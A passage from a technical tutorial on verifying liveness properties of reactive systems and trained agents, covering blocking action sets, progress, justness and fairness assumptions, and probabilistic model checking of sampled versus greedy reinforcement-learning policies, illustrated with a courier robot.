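When B grows, every locked state stays locked, and more states may become locked. Every complete path also stays complete, and more paths may become complete. Since a system satisfies a formula only if the formula holds on every complete path, a larger B makes the formula harder to satisfy. A proof for B therefore also holds for every subset of B, and a counterexample for B is also a counterexample for every superset.

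The original courier's endless wait violates R1 and R2 whatever B is, so it is a poor illustration. The table instead gives the results for a prompt courier, whose policy of always delivering at once removes the action wait.

| B | Finite complete paths end in | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Off | holds | holds |
| {request} | Off | holds | holds |
| {stop} | Off | holds | holds |
| {request, stop} | Idle or Off | holds | fails |
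| {request, stop, deliver} | any state | fails | fails |

In the last row, the customer can also prevent a delivery, for instance by never opening the door. The run may then end in Pending, and R2 fails although the robot has done all it can. Here B contains every action of the prompt courier, so every finite path is complete, and again no interesting liveness property is true.

Spronck and colleagues call the contents of B a modelling choice. In their example, a user orders and pays at a coffee machine, which then brews and delivers the coffee. The action *order* belongs in B if there may never be another user. They would also put *brew* in B to allow for a broken machine. A run may then end right after the payment, although brewing is still possible in the model.

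This is a crude way to represent a fault. For the original courier's battery to die in Pending, B would have to contain deliver and wait as well as stop. If customers may also stay away, all four actions are in B, and every finite path is complete. The "fail" transition from the previous section is more precise because it shows where the breakdown happens without changing the other assumptions.

If progress is the only other assumption, B affects only finite paths. On the coffee machine, a user can switch for ever between paying by card and paying in cash without ever paying. This path is infinite, so it is complete even if both switches are in B. B contains the actions that the environment may withhold, but does not limit how often the environment may perform them. B also does not exclude the path on which the courier waits for ever. Excluding infinite paths requires justness or fairness,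 which the next section defines.

Whether a system satisfies a safety property doesn't depend on B. Whichever B the modeller chooses, any finite path extends to a complete one, because the system can keep taking transitions either for ever or until it reaches a locked state. Any violation of a safety property occurs on a finite path, and every complete path that extends it contains the same violation. For example, the requirement that no delivery follow a stop gets the same verdict for every B. According to van Glabbeek, a formula describes a safety property if it contains only propositions, negated propositions, ∧, ∨, G, weak next and "weak until", a version of U that also holds if its first formula stays true for ever.

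### Stating that a system is ready for an input

Putting coin in B creates a new way for faults to go undetected. A vending machine whose slot jams after the first pretzel satisfies G(coin ⇒ F pretzel) when B = {coin}, because it produces a pretzel for the only coin it ever accepts. The formula G(pretzel ⇒ F coin) fails for this machine, but it also fails for the working one, so it doesn't reveal the fault.

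Van Glabbeek evaluates the second formula with coin removed from B, which leaves B = ∅. The sound machine then satisfies G(pretzel ⇒ F coin), while the jammed machine violates it because its only complete path ends after one pretzel. Removing coin from B assumes that the customer is always ready to insert another coin, so if none goes in, the machine must be at fault. Van Glabbeek therefore suggests a specification that requires the first formula given {coin} and the second given ∅.

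The same technique works for any input. To require that a system be ready to accept an input, one removes that input from B and requires it to occur.

Van Glabbeek applies it to fair schedulers, such as the station manager who divides airtime among several broadcasters. In a scheduler with two clients, client 1 makes requests r1 for a task t1, client 2 makes requests r2 for a task t2, and an event e marks the end of each time slot. Two of the four requirements on the scheduler depend on B. The table gives them for client 1, and those for client 2 are symmetric.

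| Requirement | Formula | B |
|---|---|---|
| FS1 | G F r1 | {r2} |
| FS2 | G(r1 ⇒ F t1) | {r1, r2} |

FS2 has the same form as R1 and requires the scheduler to grant every request. Van Glabbeek tests it on a scheduler that endlessly repeats the sequence r1, r2, t1, e, t2, e. This scheduler accepts a request from client 1 and then serves nobody until client 2 has also made one. In ordinary LTL, the formula of FS2 holds because the second request always arrives. If the environment can block r1 and r2, the run may end right after r1, and the formula fails. It should fail, because client 1 should not have to wait for client 2 to make a request.

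FS1 looks odd at first, because it requires infinitely many requests although clients are free to make none. But here r1 is outside B. FS1 assumes that client 1 always wants to make another request, allows client 2 to stay silent, and requires that client 1 succeed again and again. (Van Glabbeek states FS1 with justness in place of progress, since the scheduler might otherwise attend to client 2 for ever.)

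Neither requirement is enough by itself. A scheduler that never accepts a request trivially satisfies FS2 but violates FS1, while one that accepts every request but never performs a task satisfies FS1 but violates FS2. Van Glabbeek finds the same pattern in mutual exclusion protocols, which ensure that at most one of several processes uses a shared resource at a time. A protocol that does nothing meets all his requirements except the requirement that a process can apply for the resource when it wishes to.

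For the courier, removing request from B leaves {stop}. R3 then requires the robot to accept the next order after every delivery, unless the operator stops it. The prompt courier meets this requirement. A courier that locked its order hatch after the first delivery would violate it, because a run could end after the hatch locked, with stop as the only action left. R3 is therefore a reasonable requirement on the robot, although under the default criterion it made an unreasonable demand on customers. To cover the first order, the specification also needs F(request ∨ stop) given {stop}. The same technique applies to the stop button, which is another input the robot must accept.

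### Whether this requires a new logic

Van Glabbeek writes that standard LTL cannot express FS2 correctly. This is true if the model is fixed, but a modeller who is free to change the model can often get the same verdicts from standard LTL by using the self-loops described in the previous section.

Take a transition system P and a set B. Add a silent self-loop to every B-locked state, including the deadlocks, and call the result P′. A silent transition carries no visible action, so in the translation from actions to propositions it only repeats the current state. If progress is the only assumption, then for every formula φ without X,

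*P satisfies φ given B if and only if P′ satisfies φ in ordinary LTL.*

The proof again uses the fact that repeated states don't affect formulas without X.

Suppose first that φ holds on all infinite paths of P′, and take any path of P that is complete given B. If the path is infinite, it is also a path of P′, so φ holds on it. If it is finite, it ends in a locked state, and taking the new loop forever extends it to an infinite path of P′. This infinite path satisfies φ and differs from the finite path only by repeating the last state, so φ holds on the finite path too.

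Now suppose that φ holds on all paths of P that are complete given B, and take any infinite path of P′. From this path we delete every use of a new loop. If infinitely many transitions remain, they form an infinite path of P. If only finitely many remain, the original path eventually loops forever in some locked state, and the remaining path is finite and ends in that state. In both cases the remaining path is complete given B, so it satisfies φ. Restoring the loops only repeats states, so φ also holds on the original path of P′.

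For the courier with B = {request, stop}, this means adding loops to Idle and Off. R3 then fails on the infinite path where the courier makes one delivery and afterwards loops in Idle. Any LTL model checker can find this path. As before, a modeller should combine the parts of a larger system before adding loops.

The equivalence does not hold for formulas about the next step. One example is the requirement that the first event after a delivery, if there is one, be a request or a stop. With N for weak next, this is G(deliver ⇒ N N(request ∨ stop)), where the first N leads from the delivery to Idle and the second leads to the next event. The courier satisfies the formula given B, since a path that ends in Idle has no next event. The formula fails in the model with loops because the position after Idle may be Idle again.

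Van Glabbeek gives a translation into standard LTL that also handles X, justness and fairness. It adds a self-loop to every state and new propositions that record which transitions are possible and which occur, then uses these propositions to exclude unwanted paths. He warns against concluding that standard LTL is equally expressive, because new propositions can encode almost anything. If every formula of another logic had its own new proposition, true exactly where the formula holds, one could "translate" that logic into LTL without using any temporal operators.

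The simpler construction needs no new propositions, but it needs a separate model for each B. The prompt courier should satisfy R2 given {request, stop} and R3 given {stop}. In ordinary LTL, checking R2 requires a model with a loop on Idle, while checking R3 requires a model without that loop, and someone has to keep the two models consistent. In reactive temporal logic, both claims refer to the same model.

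For formulas without X and with progress alone, then, the annotation adds no power to detect errors. It states the assumption about the environment next to each claim, where a reader can check it, and it allows several values of B in one specification. In earlier work with Höfner, van Glabbeek fixed B once for a whole application, so a specification could not combine requirements such as FS1 and FS2, which need different values of B. One of their earlier versions of FS1 placed a buffer between each client and the scheduler, and required the combined system to satisfy the other requirements. The buffer accepts a request and tries to pass it on. If the scheduler refuses it, the accepted request never gets its task, which violates FS2. This works, but it is much harder to see what the buffer is for than to understand a statement that r1 is outside B.

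### Random customers

In an MDP, the modeller also has to decide who takes the loop on Idle. The loop represents the customer and the operator doing nothing, so it should not be an action that the robot's policy can choose or decline.

Modelling the customer's orders as random can also remove the possibility of blocking. Suppose an order arrives in Idle with probability 0.1 at each step and nothing happens otherwise. The probability that no order arrives within n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. R3 then holds with probability 1, as if request were outside B. A simulator that generates orders this way contains the same assumption, whether or not its designer intended it. To represent a customer who may never return, the model needs either a transition with positive probability to a state where no more orders arrive, or a choice for the environment without fixed probabilities.

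### Cooperation as the antecedent of an implication

A common alternative to B is to write the environment's cooperation into the formula, in the form "assumption ⇒ duty". For the courier one might write

G F request ⇒ G(request ⇒ F deliver)

so that the robot has to deliver every order provided that customers keep ordering. But a robot that takes one order and then waits for ever satisfies this formula. A request can occur only in Idle, and this robot never returns there. The number of requests is therefore finite, the assumption is false, and the implication is true. If developers trained an agent to satisfy the formula, endless waiting would count as success just as much as perfect service.

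Judging the assumption on the whole infinite trace, which solved the problem for the robot vacuum cleaner, doesn't help here because the courier runs for ever and still makes the assumption false by leaving customers no opportunity to order. By contrast, R2 given {request, stop} fails for the waiting robot, as it should.

Readiness is even harder to express as an implication. The action request occurs only when a customer asks and the robot accepts, so "if requests keep occurring, the robot keeps accepting them" becomes G F request ⇒ G F request, which is true of every system. A useful version needs a separate proposition for the customer's wish to order, such as a bell ringing, which the robot must not be able to influence. Removing request from B assumes a willing customer and needs no such proposition.

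An implication is safe to use when the system cannot make its antecedent false. Van Glabbeek's translation puts progress, justness and fairness in the antecedent. He relies on feasibility, which means that every finite path can be extended to a complete one, so no finite behaviour of the system can rule out all the runs that the assumption allows. B-progress is always feasible, by the argument given above for safety properties.

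The same condition can be used to check assumptions that a developer writes by hand. The developer fixes a deterministic policy, so that every remaining choice belongs to the environment, and tests whether each reachable state still has a continuation on which the assumption holds. The policy that always waits fails the test for G F request, since after the first order no continuation contains another. The policy that always delivers also fails, because no further request can come from Off. In this second case the operator has made the assumption false. A failed test therefore shows that the implication may be vacuous, but the developer still has to find out whose action is responsible.

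The implication can't be written in some logics. Spronck and colleagues work in the modal μ-calculus, whose formulas describe the branching of a system's possible futures rather than single paths, so one cannot write separate formulas for "this path is complete" and "this path is good" and join them by an implication. They therefore provide template formulas that combine the two conditions and take B as a parameter, and they prove the templates correct.

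### Responsibility when the agent may refuse

Two parties usually share an action, so choosing which actions belong in B partly means assigning responsibility. Van Glabbeek treats every action of the fair scheduler as a communication that occurs only if the scheduler and the client are both ready. But he puts only the requests in B, not the tasks, because a scheduler shouldn't count as faulty just because a client declines its turn.

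His treatment of mutual exclusion follows the same principle. A process may never want the shared resource, so the action of applying for it is in B. The process could also refuse to enter once the protocol lets it in, but that would not be the protocol's fault, so entering is outside B. The process alone controls whether it gives the resource up, but this action is also outside B because every such protocol relies on no process keeping the resource forever. An action may thus lie outside B because the environment cannot block it or because the environment is assumed not to.

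In these examples, the client is the one who may refuse. An agent such as the courier may also turn down an order, and B = {request, stop} can then hide the refusal. Suppose the robot's policy rejects every customer. In the model with this policy fixed, request no longer leads out of Idle, and a run may end there at once. R1 and R2 hold trivially, and the path is the same as one on which no customer ever came. The refusal shows up in the readiness requirement F(request ∨ stop) given {stop}, which fails for this robot because a run can end in Idle without a request even though customers are willing.

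Suppose instead that the robot may decline an order after accepting and inspecting it. The model then needs the action refuse from Pending to Idle, and R2 must permit refuse as a third outcome. The customer cannot prevent a refusal, so refuse belongs outside B. If the policy will never deliver a particular order, refuse and stop may be the only actions left in Pending. The run cannot end there when refuse is outside B, so the robot eventually refuses the order unless the operator stops it first. If refuse were in B, the run could end with the order still open, and the modified R2 would fail.

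B also depends on which system is being verified. In a specification for the app through which customers place orders, the robot is part of the environment, so deliver belongs in B because the robot can block it. Request stays out of B if the app sends orders by itself. If the app's designers leave deliver out of B, their proof assumes that the robot delivers, and the robot's specification must require it to. R2 would not be enough, since it also permits the operator to stop the robot before the delivery.

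## Progress, justness and fairness assumptions

R2 requires a delivery or a stop after every request. The set B does not rule out the original courier waiting forever, so proving that this courier satisfies R2 requires a further assumption.

One completeness criterion is stronger than another if it excludes more paths. A stronger criterion makes more liveness properties true, but each proof then depends on a stronger assumption about the world. Like the choice of B, the criteria below do not affect safety properties, at least in finite models.

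### Three bars

Van Glabbeek introduces the assumptions with three examples about Bart, who wants a beer.

In the first example, Bart is the only customer in a bar with one barman. If every path counts as complete, the run may end before the barman pours Bart a beer. The progress assumption excludes this run, because pouring is possible and nothing outside the model can block it.

In the second example, Bart is still alone in London, while Alice and Cameron drink one beer after another in Tokyo. The two bars are unconnected, but a modeller has described them as a single system. One infinite path of this system has the Tokyo bar serving beer for ever while the London barman never serves Bart. Progress allows this path because something always happens, but justness excludes it because nothing in Tokyo uses the London barman or anything else needed to serve Bart.

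In the third example, all three customers stand at the same bar. The only barman never serves anyone twice in a row, and each customer is ready for the next beer as soon as somebody else has been served. The barman can then alternate between Alice and Cameron forever. Justness allows this because each beer for Alice or Cameron occupies the barman, whom Bart also needs. Weak fairness rules it out because the barman can serve Bart at every point but never does.

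| Assumption | Bart alone | London and Tokyo | One shared barman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Progress | Bart gets a beer | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Justness | Bart gets a beer | Bart gets a beer | no guarantee |
| Weak fairness | Bart gets a beer | Bart gets a beer | Bart gets a beer |

### Concurrency and justness

Justness depends on which transitions interfere with each other. A transition system does not contain this information, so the modeller supplies it as a concurrency relation. A transition t is concurrent with a transition u if u affects nothing that t needs. No transition is concurrent with itself. The relation must also guarantee that if t is possible and only transitions that affect nothing t needs occur, then a transition that has the same label as t and needs some of the same resources is still possible afterwards.

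*A path is just given B if, whenever a non-blocking transition t is possible in a state on the path, the path from that state onwards contains a transition that is not concurrent with t.*

The later transition may be t itself or one with an action in B, since a customer's request can also occupy the robot. Justness implies progress, because a path that halts where a non-blocking transition is possible has no later transition and so cannot be just.

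In a system built from components, the concurrency relation usually follows from the design: two transitions are concurrent if they involve different components. The relation can also be one-sided. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give the example of a driver at a red traffic light, who must wait for the light to change, while the light can turn green at any time, whatever the driver does.

Justness also solves the earlier problem of the lift door, which might never close if Off had a self-loop. The loop uses only the courier, so a path that repeats it for ever while the door stays open is not just.

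### Tasks and fairness

Fairness assumptions refer to tasks, which are sets of transitions. For example, the three transitions that lead to a beer for Bart form a task. They start from the initial state, the state after Alice's beer and the state after Cameron's. A task is possible in a state if at least one of its non-blocking transitions leaves that state, and it occurs when the system takes any of the task's transitions.

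- A path is weakly fair if every task that is possible in all states from some point on occurs infinitely often.
- A path is strongly fair if every task that is possible again and again occurs infinitely often.

These definitions apply to infinite paths. On a finite path, both kinds of fairness reduce to progress, provided that every non-blocking transition belongs to some task.

In LTL, weak fairness for one task is G(G possible ⇒ F occurs), and strong fairness is G(G F possible ⇒ F occurs). Strong fairness requires the task to occur under a weaker condition, so it excludes more paths.

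Spronck and colleagues' coffee machine, whose user can switch forever between card and cash without paying, shows the difference between weak and strong fairness. Suppose none of these actions is blocking, and *card* and *cash* are separate tasks. Weak fairness allows the endless switching because neither task is possible in every state, but strong fairness excludes it because both are possible again and again. If the modeller renames both actions *pay* and treats them as one task, paying is possible in every state, so weak fairness is enough to exclude the endless switching.

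A verdict can thus depend on how the modeller groups transitions into tasks. Some methods generate tasks automatically, for example one for each action or program instruction. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call this global fairness. Under local fairness, the modeller declares the tasks by hand, and can require a beer for Bart, for example, without requiring one for Cameron.

### The courier under each assumption

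Let B = {request, stop}, as before. The prompt courier, which has no wait action, satisfies R2 under the progress assumption but not without it, because the robot might otherwise halt in Pending.

Neither progress nor justness rules out the original courier waiting forever. Deliver is the only relevant non-blocking transition that never occurs, and every wait interferes with it because both transitions use the robot.

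This last step depends on what "wait" means. Deliver is still possible after each wait, so a one-sided concurrency relation could consistently treat wait as not interfering with deliver. That would be correct if wait were the tick of a wall clock, and justness would then rule out waiting forever. But if the robot itself decides to wait, it cannot deliver at the same moment, so the two actions interfere.

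Weak fairness for the task {deliver} rules out the path, because deliver is possible in every state after the request but never occurs. Every complete path must then leave Pending after each request, by a delivery or a stop, so R2 holds.

Strong fairness becomes necessary if the robot leaves Pending while it waits. Suppose that instead of wait, the robot has an action depart, which leads from Pending to a new state, Away, and an action return, which leads back. It can then alternate between the two states forever without delivering. Weak fairness allows this path because deliver is impossible in Away.

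| Assumption | Prompt courier | Courier that can wait | Courier that can drive away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R2 fails | R2 fails | R2 fails |
| Progress | R2 holds | R2 fails | R2 fails |
| Justness | R2 holds | R2 fails | R2 fails |
| Weak fairness for deliver | R2 holds | R2 holds | R2 fails |
| Strong fairness for deliver | R2 holds | R2 holds | R2 holds |

Van Glabbeek and Höfner regard the difference between the last two columns as a defect of weak fairness, since splitting one action into two smaller ones may change only the level of detail.

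R1, which requires a delivery after every request, fails under every assumption in the table because the operator may still press stop first. R3 also fails under all of them because customers and the operator can block every action in Idle, and fairness does not require blocked actions to occur.

### When the assumption is about the agent

The proof of R2 under weak fairness is correct but of little use for determining whether the robot delivers. The assumption excludes exactly the progressing paths on which the robot stays in Pending forever, and these are exactly the progressing paths that violate R2. The assumption and the conclusion are therefore equivalent on the courier's runs.

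Van Glabbeek and Höfner give an example with the same structure. Bob keeps trying to call Alice. She can either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple, after which she faces the same choice. Under every weak or strong fairness assumption in their survey, Bob eventually gets through, because the call is always possible. Yet Alice may have broken up with him and never answer. Neither progress nor justness leads to the false conclusion that Bob must get through, since Alice takes part both in answering the phone and in eating the apple.

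They take this to be the normal case. A fairness assumption amounts to the belief that whoever tries often enough will succeed, and they see nothing in physics to support it. In their evaluation, progress and justness are "typically warranted", but no version of weak or strong fairness is.

A learning agent's policy determines whether it answers or eats an apple, and that policy is what is being verified. Training may have produced a policy that waits forever because waiting was safe or because deliveries earned too little reward. A fairness assumption about `deliver` rules out this outcome before the check begins.

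Fixing the policy first avoids the circularity. If the policy always waits, the resulting model has no deliver transition, so the task is never possible and R2 fails even under strong fairness. If the policy is random, its probabilities may replace the assumption, as the next section explains.

Some proof methods assume fairness implicitly. A common way to verify a process is to show that it is weakly bisimilar to a simpler one, which roughly means that each can match the other's steps if internal steps are ignored. Van Glabbeek and Höfner point out that carrying a liveness property over in this way relies on full fairness, the strongest assumption in their survey. Under full fairness, a goal counts as inevitable if the system can still reach it, without using blocking actions, from every state it may get into. If a modeller treats wait as an internal step, the original courier is weakly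 bisimilar to the prompt courier. R2 then carries over to the original courier, even though that robot may never deliver anything and the most that can be said is that it always still can.

### Assumptions about everything else

A better use of fairness is van Glabbeek and Höfner's main example, the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel and resends each one until an acknowledgement arrives. No protocol can succeed if the channel loses every message. Assuming that the channel doesn't fail for ever makes it possible to look for errors in the protocol itself. The courier's designers could make the same assumption about the radio link that carries its orders. They can support it by measuring how often messages get lost.

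Fairness assumptions can also replace details that a model omits. A specification might require a lift to serve every waiting robot without specifying a queue or a fixed rota. Whoever builds the lift then has to guarantee fairness. A model may also omit unknown probabilities. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, in finite models, reaching a goal is guaranteed under strong fairness with one task per transition exactly when the system reaches it with probability 1, whatever positive probabilities the transitions have. This result justifies the assumption where there is real randomness, such as radio noise, but doesn't show that a policy gives every available action a positive probability.

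A fairness assumption in a specification is a requirement that the implementation must meet, whereas one used to verify a finished system is a condition on the result, which may not hold if the system is unfair. For example, a developer may write "deliver is treated fairly" into the specification of a courier that has yet to be trained, but after training, someone has to check that the policy complies.

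Schedulers may also fall short of what a proof assumes, because strong fairness can require a lot of memory. Van Glabbeek and Höfner discuss a clerk who serves customers at n windows, and cite Fischer and Paterson's result that a strongly fair schedule needs at least n! storage states, compared with n for a weakly fair one. For ten windows, that is at least 3,628,800 states compared with ten. It is therefore worth checking that a real scheduler provides strong fairness before assuming it.

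Even weak fairness can make a poor design look acceptable. In van Glabbeek's "gatekeeper" protocol for mutual exclusion, every process that has applied for the shared resource eventually gets it, assuming only progress. But the gatekeeper can keep serving one process forever while another is ready to apply, and only weak fairness rules this out. Van Glabbeek expects most researchers to reject the protocol, because it avoids neglecting applicants by making it hard to apply. A courier robot that controlled when its order hatch opened could meet R2 in the same way.

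For each task, a developer can ask what controls the choice between that task and its alternatives. If a network or scheduler controls it, the developer can check for evidence that it behaves fairly. If the agent controls it, the fairness claim is one of the properties to verify.

### Building the assumptions into branching-time formulas

LTL evaluates "assumption ⇒ property" on each path separately. An unfair path satisfies the implication trivially because the assumption is false on it, so the property needs to hold only on the fair paths.

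In a branching-time logic such as the modal μ-calculus, the same implication relates two claims, each about all paths from a state. "If every path from here is fair, then every path from here leads to a delivery" is vacuously true in Pending, because the endless wait is an unfair path and makes the condition false. The intended claim is that every fair path from here leads to a delivery, which requires checking fairness and delivery on the same path.

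Spronck and colleagues solve this by describing a counterexample, a single path that is complete and violates the property, and stating that none exists. Their template has slots for the events that create an obligation, the events that discharge it, and, if needed, events that end the period in which it applies. R2 needs only the first two. With progress as the assumption, it becomes

¬⟨Act* · request⟩ νX.([non-B] false ∨ ⟨Act ∖ {deliver, stop}⟩ X)

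where Act is the set of all actions and non-B contains the non-blocking ones. The part after ¬ describes the counterexample. Some sequence of actions ends with a request and leads to a state in a set X. In every state of X, either no non-blocking action is possible, so the run may end there, or some action other than deliver and stop leads to another state in X. The symbol νX selects the largest set that fits this description, which allows the path to stay in X for ever.

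For the original courier, Pending belongs to X because wait leads back to it, so a counterexample exists and R2 fails. For the prompt courier, Pending does not belong to X, because deliver is non-blocking, so the run cannot end there, and the only ways out are deliver and stop. R2 therefore holds. Adding deliver to B would put Pending back into X, since the run could then end with the order open.

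Justness and weak fairness are harder to express because they concern a whole infinite path, while a formula of this kind has to be checked state by state. Spronck and colleagues observe that both assumptions amount to requiring, for every state on the path, that each non-blocking action possible in that state is dealt with after finitely many steps.

| Assumption | What deals with a possible action |
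|---|---|
| Justness | The action occurs, or another action interferes with it |
| Weak fairness | The action occurs, or it becomes impossible |

The same template covers both rows. In Pending, each wait meets the requirement that justness imposes for deliver, so waiting forever is still a counterexample. Weak fairness excludes this counterexample because waiting never disables deliver.

Strong fairness does not fit this template. An action that has become impossible may become possible again, and no finite stretch of a path shows whether this will keep happening. The formula for strong fairness therefore has a case for every non-empty set of non-blocking actions, in which those actions occur infinitely often and all others eventually become impossible for good. With 20 non-blocking actions, there are 1,048,575 such sets. Spronck and colleagues consider the formula impractical beyond small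 models and leave open whether a more efficient one exists.

Spronck and colleagues test the weak fairness template on Dekker's algorithm, an early mutual exclusion protocol for two processes. Groote and Keiren had earlier analysed the algorithm with the model checker mCRL2, which found a path on which a process waits forever. They called the path unfair, without defining fairness, and changed the formula to exclude it, but the tool then found another such path. With the template, the property also failed at first, because the action labels did not show which process was acting, so a read by one process could count as the other's. The property held once Spronck and colleagues had added the process to each label and made the decision to apply for the resource a blocking action. A formula written to exclude one particular path would have hidden this fault in the description of the tasks.

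### Replacing fairness with time

Modelling how long things take can also exclude an unwanted infinite path. Van Glabbeek demonstrates this with Peterson's algorithm, another mutual exclusion protocol for two processes. The property in question is starvation-freedom, which means that every process that needs the resource eventually gets it.

To apply for the resource, process A must write to a memory register that process B also reads. Van Glabbeek assumes atomicity, meaning that a read and a write of the same register cannot overlap, so if B starts reading first, A must wait. B may then obtain, use and release the resource, apply again, and start another read before A begins to write. This can repeat forever under speed independence, the traditional requirement that a protocol must work whatever the relative speeds of the processes. Justness doesn't prevent this, because the read and the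 write both need the register. Starvation-freedom therefore depends on weak fairness, and van Glabbeek argues that the same is true of every other mutual exclusion protocol under atomicity and speed independence.

Without speed independence, the problem has a simple solution. If A starts to write whenever the register has been free for a time t₀, and B always spends at least t₀ using the resource, then A can write during B's first turn.

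Van Glabbeek expresses this idea without numbers by adding a time-out action, which marks the end of an activity of unspecified but positive length. A system can take a time-out only if no other step is immediately possible. He places one after a process obtains the resource and before it releases it. While B is using the resource, A can write immediately, so A's write must happen before B's time-out. Starvation-freedom then holds under progress alone, without fairness or justness.

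The result depends on which instructions take time. If every instruction did, starvation-freedom would again require justness. Even in the main version, justness is needed to show that a process can apply for the resource when it needs it and that it completes the steps that follow releasing it.

Many learning agents act at fixed intervals, for example by choosing one action every tenth of a second. For these agents, time bounds can sometimes replace a fairness assumption about their surroundings. Suppose two courier robots share a charging station that stays free for at least 30 seconds between uses, and a waiting robot docks within five seconds of finding it free. Each robot then gets its turn. Engineers can measure both times, whereas the assumption that "the station is shared fairly" gives them no definite quantity to measure.

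Simulators often contain such timing assumptions. If a simulator advances every component by one step at a time, no component can complete a cycle while another stands still. A liveness property that holds in the simulator may therefore fail on hardware whose components run at their own speeds.

Modelling waiting as a time-out does not show that an agent will act when it can. If the courier's wait were a time-out, the robot could never wait in Pending while the customer was ready for the delivery, and R2 would follow from progress. This would be accurate for a controller that lets time pass only when it has nothing else to do. But a learned policy may choose to wait even when it can deliver, so the model would again assume the property it was meant to verify. A separate timer that removed the option to wait after ten waits would justify R2, because every run would then reach a state where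 deliver and stop were the only actions left.

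## Checking a trained policy for endless idling

Whether the courier waits forever with an order open depends on its policy, so a developer can drop the fairness assumption about the robot and examine the policy instead. Test runs cannot show that the courier waits forever, because no finite run violates "eventually". The same limit applies to falsification, which is what Manganaris and colleagues call searching for a run that violates the specification. Probabilistic model checking avoids this limit by computing the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

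### From a policy to a Markov chain

The calculation starts from an MDP of the environment and a fixed policy. Suppose the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The agent then moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

These probabilities define the induced Markov chain, which no longer contains any choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) illustrates the sum with an agent that picks "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. Up leads to cell C with probability 0.8, and down with probability 0.4. The agent therefore moves to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

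A policy with memory needs a larger chain. If the policy depends on the whole history, every finite path becomes a separate state of an infinite chain, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. A finite chain is enough if the policy's memory can take only finitely many values. A robot that turns back after three tries at a door, for example, only has to remember the number of tries.

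From here on, the courier has no stop action, so R1 and R2 are equivalent. Suppose the trained policy waits in Pending with probability 0.99 and delivers with probability 0.01. An order is still open after n decisions with probability 0.99ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. The robot therefore delivers it with probability 1, after 1/0.01 = 100 decisions on average. R1 also holds with probability 1, because each order in the sequence stays open forever with probability 0, and these probabilities add up to 0.

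The path on which the robot waits forever still exists, so not every path with a request contains a delivery. But this path has probability 0, so it doesn't affect the result. Weak fairness excluded it by assumption, whereas here the policy's probabilities justify ignoring it.

### Sampled and greedy policies

This justification holds only if the deployed robot picks its actions at random. Developers often train a random policy, which tries out more actions, and then deploy its greedy version, which always takes the most probable action. The greedy courier always waits, so its chain moves from Pending to Pending with probability 1 and the courier never delivers.

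Some developers instead sharpen the probabilities by lowering a parameter called the temperature. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the probabilities of two actions, which here changes it from 1:99 to 1:9,801.

| Deployed form of the policy | Delivers eventually | Delivers within 50 decisions | Average number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 1 | 0.395 | 100 |
| Sampled at half the temperature | 1 | 0.005 | 9,802 |
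| Greedy | 0 | 0 | never delivers |

All three rows use the same trained network, so a developer has to check the form that will run on the robot. The greedy form can also do better than the others. If the policy delivered with probability 0.51, its greedy version would deliver at once.

Gross and Spieker observed such a reversal in trained networks. They trained agents for three simple games with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their program starts from a game's initial state, computes the network's action probabilities in every state the agent can reach, and uses them to build the induced chain. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the chain satisfies a formula. For comparison, they also built the chain for the greedy version of each policy.

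| Game | Event | Greedy | Sampled | States in the two chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Chicken crosses the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 123 and 496 |
| Freeway | Chicken turns back after entering the road | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21 and 272 |
| Crazy Climber | Climber collides with a falling object | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8,192 and 40,960 |
| Avoidance | Agent hits an obstacle within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 625 and 15,625 |

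In Crazy Climber, the greedy agent never collides, while the sampled agent is certain to collide eventually. Checking only the greedy version would have certified an agent that fails when its actions are sampled. The sampled version takes longer to check because it reaches more states. In this game, the check took 1,313 seconds, compared with 146 for the greedy version.

The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size doesn't limit it. It does require discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

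### What "eventually" leaves out

The value of 1.0 in Crazy Climber does not show how often the sampled agent collides. If the agent repeatedly faces even a tiny chance of collision, and that chance does not shrink towards zero, a collision is certain in the long run. By the same reasoning, a poor courier can look good because even a small chance of delivery on each attempt makes eventual delivery certain.

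Networks that choose among discrete actions usually end with a softmax function, which gives every action a positive probability. If the model is finite and a delivery remains reachable from every state the agent can get into, any memoryless softmax policy delivers with probability 1, even an untrained one. Checking "eventually" therefore gives the same answer as assuming full fairness. It tests the model of the environment but provides almost no information about the training.

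Before any numerical computation, PRISM identifies the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, using only the model's graph, according to its manual page *Other options*. A courier that delivers with probability one in a billion at each decision therefore gets the same result as one that delivers with probability one half.

A positive probability at every decision is not sufficient if the policy has unlimited memory. Suppose a courier delivers with probability 1/4 at its first decision, 1/9 at its second, 1/16 at its third, and so on. The probability that it never delivers is

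(3/4) · (8/9) · (15/16) · … = 1/2.

This robot could deliver at any moment, yet half of its runs contain no delivery.

Checking whether a policy delivers by a deadline separates good policies from bad ones much better than checking whether it eventually delivers. The sampled courier with probability 0.01 per decision eventually delivers with probability 1, but it delivers within 50 decisions with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395 and needs 299 decisions to reach a probability of 95%.

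The deadline should apply to each order separately. If one asks for the probability that all orders arrive within 50 decisions, the answer for ten orders is 0.395¹⁰, or about 0.0001. Over an endless sequence of orders it is 0 for any courier whose chance of missing the deadline never falls below some fixed positive number, however small. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Gross and Spieker use, can express a better requirement:

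In every state with a newly opened order, P≥0.95 [F≤50 deliver].

The expression in brackets means "a delivery within 50 steps", and the operator in front requires that to have a probability of at least 0.95 from that state onwards. The requirement allows an occasional late delivery, but a courier that idles cannot meet it.

### Checking all policies at once

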